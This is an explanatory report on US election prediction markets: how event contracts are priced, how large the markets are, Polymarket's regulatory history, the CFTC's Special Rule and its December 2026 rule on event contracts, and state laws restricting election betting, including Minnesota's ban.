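# Regulating election prediction markets and AI election forecasts

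## How election prediction platforms work

An election prediction platform is a website or exchange that gives a probability for the result of an election. Some platforms let people trade contracts for money, and the probability comes from the price. Others average contestants' guesses, run polls through a statistical model, or ask an AI system for an estimate. Combined monthly trading on the two leading markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, grew from $0.8 billion in July 2024 to $53 billion in July 2026, according to *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*, a Pew Research Center analysis (Radde, 2026). Most of that trading is on sports.

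US law is unsettled on who regulates these platforms. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, treats their contracts as financial instruments, while many states treat them as gambling. In October 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Betting on Democracy* counted some 120 lawsuits over the question across 28 states.

### One trade

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing if it does not. An election contract is an event contract on the result of an election or on which party controls a legislature.

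Suppose an exchange lists the question "Will candidate A win the Senate race?" and a Yes contract costs 62 cents. A trader buys 100 Yes contracts for $62. She collects $100 if A wins, a profit of $38, and loses her $62 if A loses. She can also sell before the result. If the price rises to 70 cents in October, she can sell all 100 contracts for an $8 profit.

A trader who buys a Yes contract on candidate A for 62 cents needs somebody to take the other side. That person buys a No contract, which pays $1 if A loses, for 38 cents, so the two payments add up to the dollar that the winner will collect. The exchange holds the dollar until settlement, when the outcome is decided, and then pays whichever side was right. It makes its money from fees, so unlike a bookmaker, it has no financial stake in who wins. Much of the time, the other side is a market maker, a trader (often automated) that continuously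 quotes prices to buy and sell.

A Yes contract priced at 62 cents implies a 62% chance that A wins because traders buy contracts they think are underpriced. If A's true chance of winning is *p*, a Yes contract is worth *p* dollars on average. Someone who puts A's chance at 70% values a Yes contract at 70 cents and buys it at 62, which pushes its price up. Someone who puts A's chance at 55% values a No contract at 45 cents and buys it at 38, which pushes the price of Yes down. The price settles where these two pressures balance. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) limits this reading to liquid markets, meaning those with plenty of buyers and sellers.

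The way a platform displays a price can obscure what it means. A 62-cent contract is equivalent to a bet at American odds of −163. Law360's *CFTC Warns Gambling-Style Prices Mislead Contracts Traders* reported that in August 2026 the CFTC told the exchanges it supervises to stop showing prices in ways that look like gambling odds. In September, Polymarket's international site used both formats on its *2026 Midterm Elections predictions & odds* page, which gave a 53% chance of a Democratic Senate next to a button showing a $190 payout on a $100 bet.

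### When 62 cents does not mean 62%

Fees are one reason a contract's price can differ from traders' estimates of the probability. Suppose Yes trades at 62 cents and No at 38, and the exchange charges 2 cents a contract, so buyers pay 64 cents for Yes or 40 for No. Traders who think the probability is 61% or 63% can't expect to profit from buying either contract, so they have no financial reason to correct the price. The same is true of any pricing error smaller than two points.

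Market prices can be distorted because traders' money is locked up until the election is decided. For example, if a presidential candidate has a 1% chance of winning in 2028, their Yes contract might still trade at 8 cents two years ahead. Traders could bet against the candidate by buying No at 92 cents, which would return 99 cents on average. But 92 cents in government bonds at 4% a year would grow to about 99.5 cents over the same period, with no risk. Because bonds return more than correcting the price, it stays at 8 cents. The error is smaller on exchanges that pay interest on locked-up money. Prices are therefore least reliable as probabilities when the election is far off and the field is crowded, and the distortion fades as the vote approaches.

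Thin trading can also make the displayed odds misleading. They may be the price of the last trade, and if that trade took place days ago, or if the best current offers are to buy at 50 cents and sell at 70, a displayed 62% is a poor guide to what traders now think. Most election markets are thin. *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), a study of congressional markets by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC), found that 87% of them held under $10,000 in August 2026, little enough for a modest bet to move the odds. Ten accounts made up 17% of congressional volume on Polymarket.

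Some buyers also want insurance. An importer who fears candidate A's tariffs might pay 65 cents for a contract worth 62, because it pays out if A wins, when the importer's business would suffer. This is called hedging, and it is a legitimate use of a derivative, but each such purchase moves the price away from traders' actual estimates of A's chances. The section "How accurate AI election forecasts are" covers the evidence on how much all these errors distort real forecasts.

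### The kinds of platform

A reader who sees "62%" in a headline may be looking at any of six rather different things.

| Kind | Who sets the number | Money at stake | Who could claim authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange registered with the CFTC (Kalshi, Polymarket US) | Traders, through their orders | Yes | The CFTC; many states also claim it |
| Crypto-based market abroad (Polymarket's international site) | Traders, through their orders | Yes, in crypto tokens | The CFTC and federal prosecutors if Americans trade there; state and foreign gambling authorities |
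| Research market (Iowa Electronic Markets) | Traders with small, capped accounts | Yes, a little | The CFTC, which has mostly stood aside |
| Free or prize contest (Metaculus, Manifold) | A formula over entrants' forecasts, or play-money trades | No stake; sometimes a prize | Mainly the states, under gambling and contest law |
| Statistical forecast site (Silver Bulletin) | The author of the model | No | No licensing body; general law on fraud and speech |
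| AI forecaster | A language model or other machine-learning system, and whoever set it up | Not unless it also trades | No dedicated body; the CFTC once it trades on an exchange |

The CFTC calls a registered exchange open to the general public a designated contract market. Such an exchange can list a new contract without prior approval by certifying that it complies with the law. Registered exchanges have offered event contracts since the 1990s, at first on matters such as insured property losses and the number of bankruptcies. According to the Congressional Research Service, they listed about five new ones a year between 2006 and 2020, 131 in 2021, and roughly 1,600 in 2025. The CFTC maintains that event contracts are swaps, a class of derivatives that Congress placed under the agency's exclusive jurisdiction when they trade on registered exchanges. Whether this prevents states from regulating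 these contracts is disputed (see "Whether federal commodities law overrides state gambling law").

Polymarket's international site uses the same arithmetic but handles payments, records and disputes differently. Customers pay with a crypto token pegged to the dollar, and trades are recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers. The site has relied on votes by holders of a separate crypto token to settle disputed outcomes, whereas a registered exchange follows its own published rules.

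The University of Iowa has run a research market since 1988. It caps accounts at $500 and operates under no-action letters, in which CFTC staff say they will not recommend enforcement if certain conditions are met. Metaculus users submit probabilities without staking anything, and the site combines them, giving more weight to recent ones. Some Metaculus tournaments pay prizes to the most accurate entrants. Manifold runs a market much like Kalshi's, but with play money.

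A statistical forecast comes from a model rather than a crowd of traders. A forecaster such as Nate Silver of Silver Bulletin writes a model that takes in polls, past results and economic data and simulates the election many thousands of times. If candidate A wins 6,200 of 10,000 simulations, the site publishes a 62% chance that A will win. Nobody can profit directly from showing that the model is wrong, though a reader who thinks it is can trade on Kalshi.

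An AI forecaster is a system built on a large language model, or on other machine learning, that outputs probabilities for future events. Typically, a program gives the model the question and a bundle of recent news, asks for a probability several times and takes the median. The news often contains polls, published forecasts and market prices, so the output partly reflects the other five kinds. It can also influence them, because a trader can connect the system to an exchange account or enter it in a contest. Authority is least clear for this row of the table, because the same 62% is a published opinion on a website but leads to an order on a regulated exchange when a program trades on it.

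### How big the markets are

The best post-election count for 2026 is in Pew's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026), which reports $2.69 billion in trading on the year's elections up to November 4, the day after the vote. Contests for Congress drew $1.87 billion of it and governors' races $638 million. The 2024 cycle drew $8.46 billion, of which $7.96 billion was on the presidency. The 2028 presidential race has already drawn $3.14 billion, with two years to go, which means much of the money is in the kind of distant contract whose price is a poor estimate of probability.

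These are face values. Pew counted each contract as $1 whatever the trader paid, as the local news site Fingerlakes1.com explained in *Midterm trading reached $2.7 billion on Kalshi and Polymarket, Pew finds* (2026), so a 2-cent contract on a long shot adds as much to the total as a 62-cent contract on a favourite. Counts of money wagered are much lower. ACDC put bets on House and Senate races at $133 million for 2026 by August 10 and $92.4 million for the whole 2024 cycle, for which Pew's congressional figure is $379 million. Both series show growth, but their figures are not directly comparable.

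Election trading is small compared with sports trading. Trading on the whole midterm cycle equals about 5% of the two platforms' total volume in July 2026 alone. That month was unusually busy because the football World Cup reached its final, and Pew attributes most of the rise in volume to sports. Sports reportedly account for more than 85% of Kalshi's volume, and they made up most of the activity on both platforms even in the week of the midterms.

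Election trading is also concentrated in a small share of markets. About 34,000 election markets had at least one trade in the 2026 cycle, up from roughly 2,300 in 2024, but 1,087 of them took 90% of the volume and nearly half took less than $1,000 each. A platform can show a probability for almost any race in the country, but in thousands of those races the probability is based on a few hundred dollars of trading. In 2025, a quiet year for elections, the New York City mayoral race made up about three-quarters of all election trading.

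Trading on the midterms at Kalshi had passed $1.4 billion by election day, according to *Kalshi's midterm trading tops $1.4 billion* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Since July 2024, people have traded about $11 billion on US elections at Polymarket, compared with $4.1 billion at Kalshi. Pew combined Polymarket's American and international operations, so these figures don't show how much of the money is American, although Americans could not officially trade on Polymarket for most of that period.

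### Polymarket's exile and return

In January 2022 the CFTC settled charges against Blockratize, the company behind Polymarket, for offering event contracts without registering as an exchange. The settlement required the company to pay a $1.4 million penalty and block users in the United States, according to The Defiant, a crypto news site. Sweet (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust*, that Americans regularly found ways around the block. They usually use a VPN, software that disguises a computer's location.

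After the 2024 presidential election, the FBI raided the home of Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan. ABC News' *FBI raids Polymarket founder’s home in criminal probe of election betting platform* described an investigation partly into whether the company had broken the settlement by letting Americans use the platform. The Justice Department and the CFTC later closed their inquiry into US access without bringing charges.

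The company then returned to the US market by acquiring QCEX, a small derivatives exchange that already held the federal licence Polymarket needed. It reopened to Americans at the end of 2025, and now has an American exchange and an international one. Sweet reports that executives describe the American exchange as walled off from the international one, and that they have hired former Justice Department and FBI officials to police it. An American who opens the international site sees a notice that trading is blocked, a link to the US exchange, and a button to continue in "view only mode". American voters and reporters can therefore still see the prices that foreigners set on American elections.

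Questions about access came back in May 2026, when James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Kalshi and Polymarket for documents on identity checks, geographic restrictions and suspicious trading, according to Legal Sports Report's *Reports*. In June *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Polymarket had paid people to post videos of simulated trades and exaggerated winnings, which reached Americans even though the main site was closed to them. Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis then wrote to the CFTC to ask whether it was investigating and what it had done since 2022 to keep Polymarket from targeting Americans (Senator Adam Schiff's office, 2026). The CFTC opened an inquiry into the marketing, according to several press accounts.

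The latest evidence of an inquiry into Americans' access to Polymarket is weak. On October 28 the Chinese financial site Eastmoney published a one-sentence newsflash saying that an unnamed US regulator was reportedly investigating whether Polymarket had violated its 2022 agreement to keep Americans out. If the report is right, Polymarket has more at stake than it did in 2022, because it now also owns a licensed American exchange.

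## Whether federal exchanges may list election contracts

Registered exchanges have been able to list contracts on US elections since the autumn of 2024. That September, a federal judge ruled that the CFTC had no power to ban Kalshi's contracts on control of Congress. The CFTC appealed, but dropped the appeal after the change of administration. On December 4, 2026, it approved a rule that adopts much of the judge's interpretation of the law.

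The argument is about what "involve", "gaming" and "contrary to the public interest" mean in the Special Rule, a provision of the Commodity Exchange Act.

### The Special Rule and Regulation 40.11

Until 2000 an exchange needed the CFTC's approval for each new futures contract, and had to show that the contract was not contrary to the public interest. The CFTC took this to include an economic purpose test, under which businesses had to be able to use the contract to hedge a risk or discover a price. Congress repealed the requirement in 2000 and let exchanges certify their own contracts, which can now start trading the next business day. According to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the proposal behind the new rule, the agency never banned a contract for failing the old test.

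In 2010 Congress gave the CFTC back some power to refuse. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, added the Special Rule, which applies to event contracts that "involve" any of the following:

- activity that is unlawful under federal or state law
- terrorism
- assassination
- war
- gaming
- other similar activity that the CFTC identifies by rule

The CFTC "may determine" that a contract involving an activity named in the statute is contrary to the public interest, and if it does, no registered exchange can list the contract. The agency must therefore establish both that the contract involves such an activity and that this particular contract is against the public interest. Congress defined none of the key terms.

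The CFTC implemented the Special Rule in 2011 through Regulation 40.11, which is worded more strictly than the statute. It bars exchanges from listing a contract that "involves, relates to, or references" a listed activity, and does not mention a public-interest finding. The law firm Cahill points out that, like the statute, the regulation leaves the listed activities undefined, and that nearly every attempt to apply it has led to a dispute. The CFTC now maintains that it never treated the regulation as an automatic ban, because it made a separate public-interest finding each time it refused a contract. Its orders do contain those findings, but an exchange that read only the regulation would reasonably have concluded that the listed topics were prohibited.

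### Nadex, ErisX and Kalshi

The CFTC first used the power against election contracts. The North American Derivatives Exchange (Nadex) had certified four contracts on which party would hold a majority in the House or the Senate, and ten on whether a named candidate would win the presidency. After a 90-day review, the CFTC banned all 14 on April 2, 2012. It reasoned that gaming means gambling, that state laws treat betting on elections as gambling, and that buying one of these contracts is much like placing such a bet. It also revived the economic purpose test because two senators had endorsed it in a floor discussion in 2010. The agency concluded that the contracts failed this test because nobody can predict the economic effects of an election well enough to hedge against them. It added that the contracts could damage the integrity of elections.

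Nadex never took the ban to court, so the agency's reading went untested for more than a decade. The next contracts it affected were on National Football League games. In December 2020 the exchange ErisX certified contracts that tracked the winner, point spread and total score of games. It planned to sell them only to businesses with a commercial stake in the games, such as licensed sportsbooks that wanted to hedge lopsided bets. The CFTC opened a review, and ErisX withdrew the contracts on March 22, 2021, a day before the deadline. Commissioner Brian Quintenz later disclosed that staff had already drafted an order banning them.

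Kalshi certified its contracts on party control of the House and Senate in June 2023, and the CFTC banned them that September. The agency found that the contracts involved two listed activities, gaming and unlawful activity. It reasoned that gambling includes staking something of value on a contest between other people, and that an election is such a contest. Many states also prohibit betting on elections, and in its view anyone who bought a contract would be placing such a bet.

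In assessing the public interest, the CFTC found that the economic consequences of which party controls a chamber of Congress are not direct enough to make the contracts useful for hedging. It noted that the contracts pay all or nothing and settle only once every two years. It also worried that the market would reward people for spreading misinformation about a candidate's chances, and said that, as a derivatives regulator, it was poorly placed to investigate elections.

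The argument that election contracts are poor hedges is weaker than the one about elections. An importer who buys a contract as insurance against tariffs may not know exactly what a Republican Senate would cost them, but the payout still offsets part of the loss. Many accepted derivatives are similarly rough hedges. The concern about misinformation doesn't depend on hedging, and would have been the more interesting question for a court.

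### KalshiEX v. CFTC

No court has decided whether election contracts are contrary to the public interest. Kalshi sued over the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's order barring its election contracts, and in September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb of the federal district court in Washington struck the order down. She ruled that the contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity, so she had no reason to consider the public interest.

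Kalshi opened trading at once, but within hours the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia halted it while considering the CFTC's request to block the contracts during the appeal. On October 2, 2024, a three-judge panel refused that request. The judges called the meaning of the statute debatable. They accepted that a real threat to elections would justify blocking the contracts, but found that the CFTC had given no concrete evidence that one was likely. They left the agency free to renew its request if evidence emerged. Kalshi soon listed contracts on the presidential race as well.

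The appeals court dismissed the case in May 2025 at the CFTC's request, without ruling on the merits. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) connects the request to the change in presidential administration. The only judicial decision on whether the CFTC can ban election contracts therefore comes from one district judge, and it doesn't bind other courts.

Kalshi's argument has four steps:

1. The CFTC can ban a contract under the Special Rule only if the contract involves a listed activity.
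2. A contract involves an activity if the event it pays out on is that activity. The act of trading the contract doesn't count.
3. An election is not gaming, and it is not unlawful.
4. The CFTC therefore can't ban election contracts under the Special Rule, whatever it thinks of the public interest.

Both sides accept step 1, and step 4 follows from the others. The dispute is about steps 2 and 3.

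### Does trading the contract count?

The best support for Kalshi's reading of "involve" is the rest of the list. Buying a contract on a terrorist attack, an assassination or an invasion is not itself terrorism, assassination or war, so for those items "involve" can only refer to the event. Congress used the word once for the whole list, so it would be odd for "involve" to refer to the trader's own conduct when applied to gaming and unlawful activity.

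The CFTC answered in 2023 that Congress chose a broad word, "involve", and could have written a narrower rule if it had meant only contracts whose underlying event is a listed activity. The agency argued that "involve" can cover other kinds of connection, so the right question is whether the contract "considered as a whole" involves the activity. Gaming is also the only listed activity that a trader might plausibly engage in by trading.

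The trouble with this answer is clearest in the CFTC's argument about unlawful activity. Some state gambling laws cover money staked on any uncertain event, and that includes every event contract. If a trade that would break state gambling law counts as "unlawful activity", then contracts on rainfall and unemployment involve unlawful activity too. The CFTC could reply that the second half of the test protects harmless contracts, since it would never find a rainfall contract contrary to the public interest. But then Congress's list of six activities would be unnecessary, because unlawful activity alone would cover every event contract.

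This objection seems to me decisive against the unlawful-activity argument but weaker against the gaming argument. There the agency limited itself to bets on contests, which include elections but not rainstorms.

### Is an election gaming?

If "gaming" means gambling, as the CFTC argued, the term would cover almost no contracts under Kalshi's reading of "involve". The event behind a contract would itself have to be gambling, such as a poker tournament or a lottery draw. A contract on the Super Bowl would not qualify, because football players aren't gambling. Yet Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the Special Rule, gave contracts on the Super Bowl, the Kentucky Derby and the Masters golf tournament as examples of what the CFTC should be able to stop.

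Kalshi responded by reading "gaming" as the playing of games. A contract on the Super Bowl then involves gaming because football is a game, and a contract on the Senate doesn't because an election isn't one. The company's lawyers offered sports contracts as the standard example of contracts that involve gaming, a position that became awkward when Kalshi began listing them in 2025. This reading leaves every item on the list with something to cover and fits Lincoln's examples. But "gaming" usually means gambling elsewhere in federal law, as in the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act.

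The CFTC's definition also covers Lincoln's examples, along with elections. But it covers the Oscars too, and its limits are unclear, since takeover battles and lawsuits are also contests between other people. On balance, Kalshi has the better reading of the text, though by a narrower margin than its complete victory in the district court suggests.

### Hard cases

The two readings lead to the same result for a contract on who wins a Senate seat only if the meaning of "gaming" is already settled. Contracts on matters peripheral to an election show more clearly what supporters of each reading must accept.

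A contract on whether a candidate will win by more than five points looks much like a point-spread bet, which ErisX wanted to offer on football. The resemblance counts against the contract if the nature of the trade matters, as the CFTC argued in 2023. It is irrelevant if only the underlying event matters, because a vote count is not a game, whether the contract is on the winner or the margin.

A contract on whether a judge will order a recount pays out on a court order, which is lawful. But if the lawsuit alleges illegal voting, the contract arguably "relates to" unlawful activity, so the 2011 regulation would cover it, while Kalshi's reading would not. A contract on whether a court will find that at least 1,000 people voted illegally is a harder case. Kalshi could say that it pays out on a judge's finding. But a contract on inflation pays out on a statistical agency's finding and is still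 commonly understood to be about prices, which suggests that this contract is about illegal voting.

An indictment is a grand jury's accusation, and grand juries sometimes accuse innocent people. A contract on whether candidate A will be indicted by October therefore pays out on a lawful act, though it concerns an alleged crime. The 2011 wording would probably cover the contract, and the "considered as a whole" test might too.

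Both sides agree that a contract on whether candidate A will be assassinated involves a listed activity. An ordinary contract on whether A will win is harder, because a No contract pays if somebody kills A before the vote. Neither reading treats this as an assassination contract, since the event is still the election, but a killer could profit from it. An exchange can reduce that incentive with a term that settles the contract at its last price before a candidate's death. However, the term makes the payout depend expressly on the death, so on a literal reading it moves the contract closer to the banned category, even though a contract without the term is more dangerous.

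### The June 2026 proposal

In May 2024, while the Kalshi case was pending, the CFTC proposed a rule that would define gaming to include betting on elections and ban contracts on the listed activities as a class, without case-by-case findings. The agency withdrew the proposal in February 2026. In the CFTC announcement, its new chairman, Michael Selig, called the proposal the previous administration's "frolic into merit regulation", meaning an attempt to judge which contracts should be allowed.

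In March the agency asked the public for ideas and received about 3,500 comments, some 300 of them detailed. In June it published a new proposal that reverses its 2023 position on all three disputed phrases.

| Phrase | The 2023 Kalshi order | The June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| "Involve" | The contract as a whole has some connection with the activity | The contract's settlement depends on something that happens within the activity |
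| "Gaming" | Gambling, including money staked on other people's contests | A rule-governed activity, typically for recreation or entertainment, with measurable outcomes that depend on luck, skill or athletic ability |
| "Contrary to the public interest" | A form of the old economic purpose test, plus other concerns such as election integrity | A published list of factors, without the economic purpose test |

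The CFTC set out a three-step inquiry. It would first ask whether the product is an event contract covered by the Special Rule, which excludes contracts on changes in interest rates, exchange rates, inflation and similar financial measures. It would then ask whether the contract involves a listed activity. It would weigh the public interest only if the answer was yes, considering how much useful information the price gives, how exposed the market is to abuse, and whether the exchange can police it.

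Under the CFTC's proposal, an ordinary election contract does not involve a listed activity. Candidates have rules to follow, and the result may depend on their skill, but people don't typically run for office for recreation or to entertain others. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts* reports that the agency classed elections and awards as contests rather than gaming. Sports do meet the definition of gaming. The CFTC would therefore give up the power to review the election contracts it had twice banned, but could still review the sports contracts that make up most of Kalshi's trading. It also wrote that its 2012 order against Nadex had relied on an incorrect view of the economic purpose test.

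For contracts that do involve a listed activity, the proposal laid down a timetable.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Within 10 days of listing | The CFTC opens a review by explaining in writing which activity and which concerns are at issue |
| Day 15 of the review | The head of the CFTC's market oversight division sends the exchange a statement of concerns |
| Day 30 | The exchange may respond and offer changes to the contract |
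| Day 60 | The division head may recommend a decision to the commissioners, with a copy to the exchange |
| Day 70 | The exchange may respond again |
| Day 90 | The commissioners may ban the contract, with written findings |

If the commissioners issue no order by day 90, the review ends and the contract stays listed, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes. Only the exchange can ask for or agree to more time. The CFTC can request that trading stop during the review, but it believes the statute gives it no power to require this. It accepts that some contracts will therefore trade for weeks before it bans them and traders' positions are closed out.

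### The rule approved on December 4

The CFTC approved its final rule on event contracts on December 4, 2026 (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). The rule amends Regulation 40.11 and adds guidance in a new Appendix F. It takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, so February 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the regulation's 2011 wording remains in force.

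The final rule keeps the change that matters most for elections. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed 2026) describes a definition under which a contract involves a listed activity only if something that happens in that activity determines its settlement. This writes Kalshi's second step into federal regulation. A contract on who wins the Senate settles on an election, which is not a listed activity. The CFTC could therefore ban it under the Special Rule only by treating the election itself as gaming or as unlawful, which the June definition of gaming rules out.

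Among the harder cases, the new definition clears the contract on an ordinary recount order and, most likely, the one on an indictment. Both would have been in doubt under the 2011 wording, "relates to, or references." The new definition leaves more doubt about the contract on a court's finding of illegal votes and the election contract with a special term for a candidate's death.

CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) describes two steps rather than the proposal's three. The first is to determine whether the contract involves a listed activity, and the second is to determine whether it is contrary to the public interest. The difference is small, since the step no longer counted was only to determine whether the product was an event contract, and several commenters had already counted the test as two steps. The 10-day window for opening a review and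 the 90-day limit both remain.

The rule also makes it harder for a future CFTC to act against election contracts. Under the old regulation, a new majority of commissioners could have opened a review of the next such contract. Now they would first have to amend the rule, which means a new proposal, public comment and probably a lawsuit. They might redefine gaming, or declare election betting a "similar activity", a power the CFTC has never used. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges would interpret the statute without deferring to the agency, as they would if an opponent of election contracts challenged the current rule. The agency also has powers outside the Special Rule, chiefly over contracts that are easy to manipulate.

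### The case against the rule

Eight senators, including Jeff Merkley, asked the CFTC in April 2026 to use its existing powers to impose a categorical ban on contracts involving elections, war, terrorism and sports. The Pechanga Band of Indians, a California tribe, argued that the statute itself forbids contracts on the listed activities, that the 2011 regulation implements that ban, and that the CFTC should leave the regulation unchanged.

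The CFTC rejects the demand for an automatic ban because Congress wrote that the agency "may determine" whether a contract is contrary to the public interest. It argues that an agency with this discretion can't ban a whole class of contracts without making that decision. The trading firm Susquehanna and the Coalition for Prediction Markets, an industry group, made the same point in their comments. The argument against an automatic ban is convincing, but it doesn't explain why the CFTC should be unable to review election contracts one at a time, which "may determine" would plainly allow. That limit comes from the definitions of "involve" and "gaming", and the agency could have chosen others.

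Opponents can also cite the 2010 floor discussion as evidence of what Congress meant. Senator Dianne Feinstein said that the CFTC should be able to treat a contract as gaming if people used it mainly to speculate rather than to hedge. Most election trading would count as gaming under that test. Lincoln agreed that the agency should stop contracts that exist predominantly for gambling. The CFTC replies that the two senators seem to have been talking about different kinds of derivative, that Lincoln never expressly adopted Feinstein's test, and that courts give little weight to floor statements. Congress also knew about the economic purpose test and left it out of the text.

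The CFTC is less consistent in citing a letter that Lincoln sent from her consulting firm in April 2026 to support its approach. She wrote that the Super Bowl has "strong commercial value" because of its effects on advertising, clothing sales and hospitality, and that contracts which help people manage real economic risks should stay legal. A letter written 16 years after the vote is poorer evidence of what Congress intended than a speech made before it, and the CFTC had just explained why it gave the speech little weight.

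Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, argues that industry-friendly regulators are misapplying the Commodity Exchange Act and burdening themselves with needless administrative procedure. The timetable lends this some support, because exchanges now list many new event contracts and the CFTC has 10 days to explain in writing what is wrong with any one of them. The agency defends its approach by arguing that a ban destroys a market people rely on, so the exchange deserves a full hearing first. It also plans to review similar contracts as a group, and expects the published factors to discourage exchanges from listing doubtful ones.

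Grouping helps with the number of contracts but not with the 10-day window. That window suits a contract on Sunday's game better than one that stays open for two years, whose risks may become visible only long after it opens. This matters little for election contracts, because the definitions exclude them from the review. In October 2024 the appeals court told the CFTC that it could come back if it found concrete evidence of harm to elections. If such evidence appeared now, the agency would have to rewrite its own rule before it could use the Special Rule to act on it.

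## What gambling law says about betting on elections

The CFTC's December rule removes ordinary election contracts from the Special Rule, but it does not change state gambling law, and most states restrict betting on elections. Whether federal law overrides those restrictions for registered exchanges is disputed (see "Whether federal commodities law overrides state gambling law"). Where state law still applies, the first issue is whether buying a contract counts as placing a bet.

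### Payment, chance and prize

In most states gambling has three elements: a person pays something, the outcome depends on chance, and the winner gets a prize. A trader who buys 100 Yes contracts on candidate A for $62 has paid something, and the $100 she collects if A wins is a prize. Chance is harder to establish, because an election isn't decided at random and some people forecast it better than others.

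States differ on how much chance makes an activity gambling. Under the predominance test, an activity is gambling only if chance matters more than skill. In New York, a contest can be gambling if chance plays a material part, even if skill plays a larger one. Tennessee counts a stake as gambling if the return depends on chance to any degree.

Suppose a skilled trader buys 57-cent contracts that each have a true 62% chance of paying $1. She makes 5 cents a contract on average, but has a 38% chance of losing on any one election. Over 100 independent elections, she has a better than 80% chance of coming out ahead, and over 400, about 98%. Skill therefore predominates in the long run, but a prosecutor would point to the single trade, where chance predominates. The trader would also struggle to find 400 independent elections, because a national swing moves many races together.

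The Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025) set different tests for gambling devices and bets in the same chapter. A machine was a gambling device only if chance "principally" determined the award, whereas a bet could involve "some element of skill". An election contract fits that definition of a bet well, since the two sides agree that one will gain what the other loses. But the chapter did not count contracts to buy or sell commodities at a future date as bets, which gave an exchange an obvious defence. It also excluded insurance against "a harm or loss sustained". That exclusion would probably not cover an importer who buys an election contract to hedge against tariffs, because the contract pays if its candidate wins, whether or not tariffs cost the importer anything.

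Some statutes can apply to a bet regardless of the bettor's skill. Under New York's penal law, gambling also includes staking something of value on a future event outside the bettor's control or influence. That covers an ordinary trader on a Senate race, however good her model is. Read literally, it doesn't cover a candidate who bets on her own race, since she can influence the result.

### Laws that name elections

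A general gambling statute covers election bets only if they meet its definition of gambling. Many states removed the doubt by naming elections in their laws. Dayak (2026) counted 32 such states as of June 2026 in *More than half of states restrict betting on elections*, a Pew Research Center analysis. Of these, 23 prohibit election betting entirely and nine prohibit it in some circumstances. The other 18 states have no law specifically about it, though officials in some, such as Washington, say their general gambling laws cover it. Some of the statutes are very old. Idaho made election betting a misdemeanor in 1887, three years before it became a state.

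The 32 laws differ in whom they punish. The table shows how four of them would apply to a resident who buys $62 of contracts on a Senate race, assuming that the purchase counts as a bet and that federal law doesn't override the statute.

| State | What the election-betting law covers | Has the buyer broken it? | Has the exchange? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Making any bet on the result of any election | Yes | Doubtful, since it only matches the two sides |
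| Massachusetts | Organising or taking election bets | No | Yes |
| Oregon | Candidates betting on their own contest | Only if the buyer is the candidate | No |
| South Dakota | Bets intended to disrupt voting or influence voters | Only with that intention | Only with that intention |

The Arkansas wording, "no person shall make any bet or wager upon the result of any election", covers customers most broadly and applies to bets of any size. It is poorly suited to the present dispute because state officials are mostly pursuing the platforms. Iowa, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island, like Massachusetts, penalise organisers but not ordinary bettors.

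Other laws attach a consequence to being a voter, a candidate or an official. Utah makes it a felony for a candidate in an election to bet on it, and Wisconsin bars people who bet on a race from voting in it. In Dayak's review, Delaware and New York also take away bettors' right to vote. New York's provision is in the state constitution, which denies a vote at an election to anyone with a direct or indirect interest in a bet on its result. The same sentence disqualifies people who buy or sell votes. If an election contract is a bet, a New Yorker who bought one for 62 cents in October had no right to vote in November. Indiana and West Virginia keep people who have bet on elections from working at the polls. (The section "Campaign law and insiders who trade on elections" covers candidates and officials in more detail.)

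### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota was the first state to pass a law specifically against prediction markets. Governor Tim Walz signed a complete ban on May 18, 2026. Farm groups objected that it would outlaw the weather contracts they use to insure against bad harvests, and before the ban took effect, the legislature replaced it with one that covers only markets on listed subjects.

According to *Act Summary Chapter 118* (Burress, Johnson and Diebel, 2026), the replacement defines a prediction market as a system that lets consumers wager on certain future events that the parties' own performance does not determine. The listed events include sports, war, legal actions, deaths and elections. The law also closes the gap in the older definition of a bet by stating that prediction market shares are not the kind of commodity contract that the gambling code excludes.

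The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4511* (2026), a Senate bill closely resembling the first ban, defined a wager as a contract under which one party gains money, property or a benefit and the other loses it. The definition doesn't mention chance, so proving skill would not exempt a trader. The election clause covered any "federal, state, or local election", which includes a contract on Arizona's governor sold to someone in Duluth. From that wording alone, it is less clear whether the clause covered a French presidential election.

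The bill made it a felony to do any of the following as a business:

- create or operate a prediction market
- choose the events, hold the money, set the prices or settle the wagers
- regularly take the other side of customers' wagers, as a market maker does
- supply a market with outcome data, or with payment or location services, knowing what they are for

A news agency that sold vote counts to Kalshi for settling contracts would therefore have been at risk, but one that published the same counts for everybody would not, since the bill covered data supplied "directly" to a market. Customers who only bought contracts committed no offence under this section. The law as enacted keeps the felonies for creating, operating or facilitating a market on a prohibited event, and for advertising prediction markets.

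The United States and the CFTC sued Minnesota on May 19, the day after Walz signed the first version of the law. Kalshi and Polymarket's American exchange sued separately. Minnesota argued that gambling is for states to regulate. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office added in *Attorney General Ellison responds to prediction market lawsuits in court* (2026) that the companies could comply by blocking users in Minnesota.

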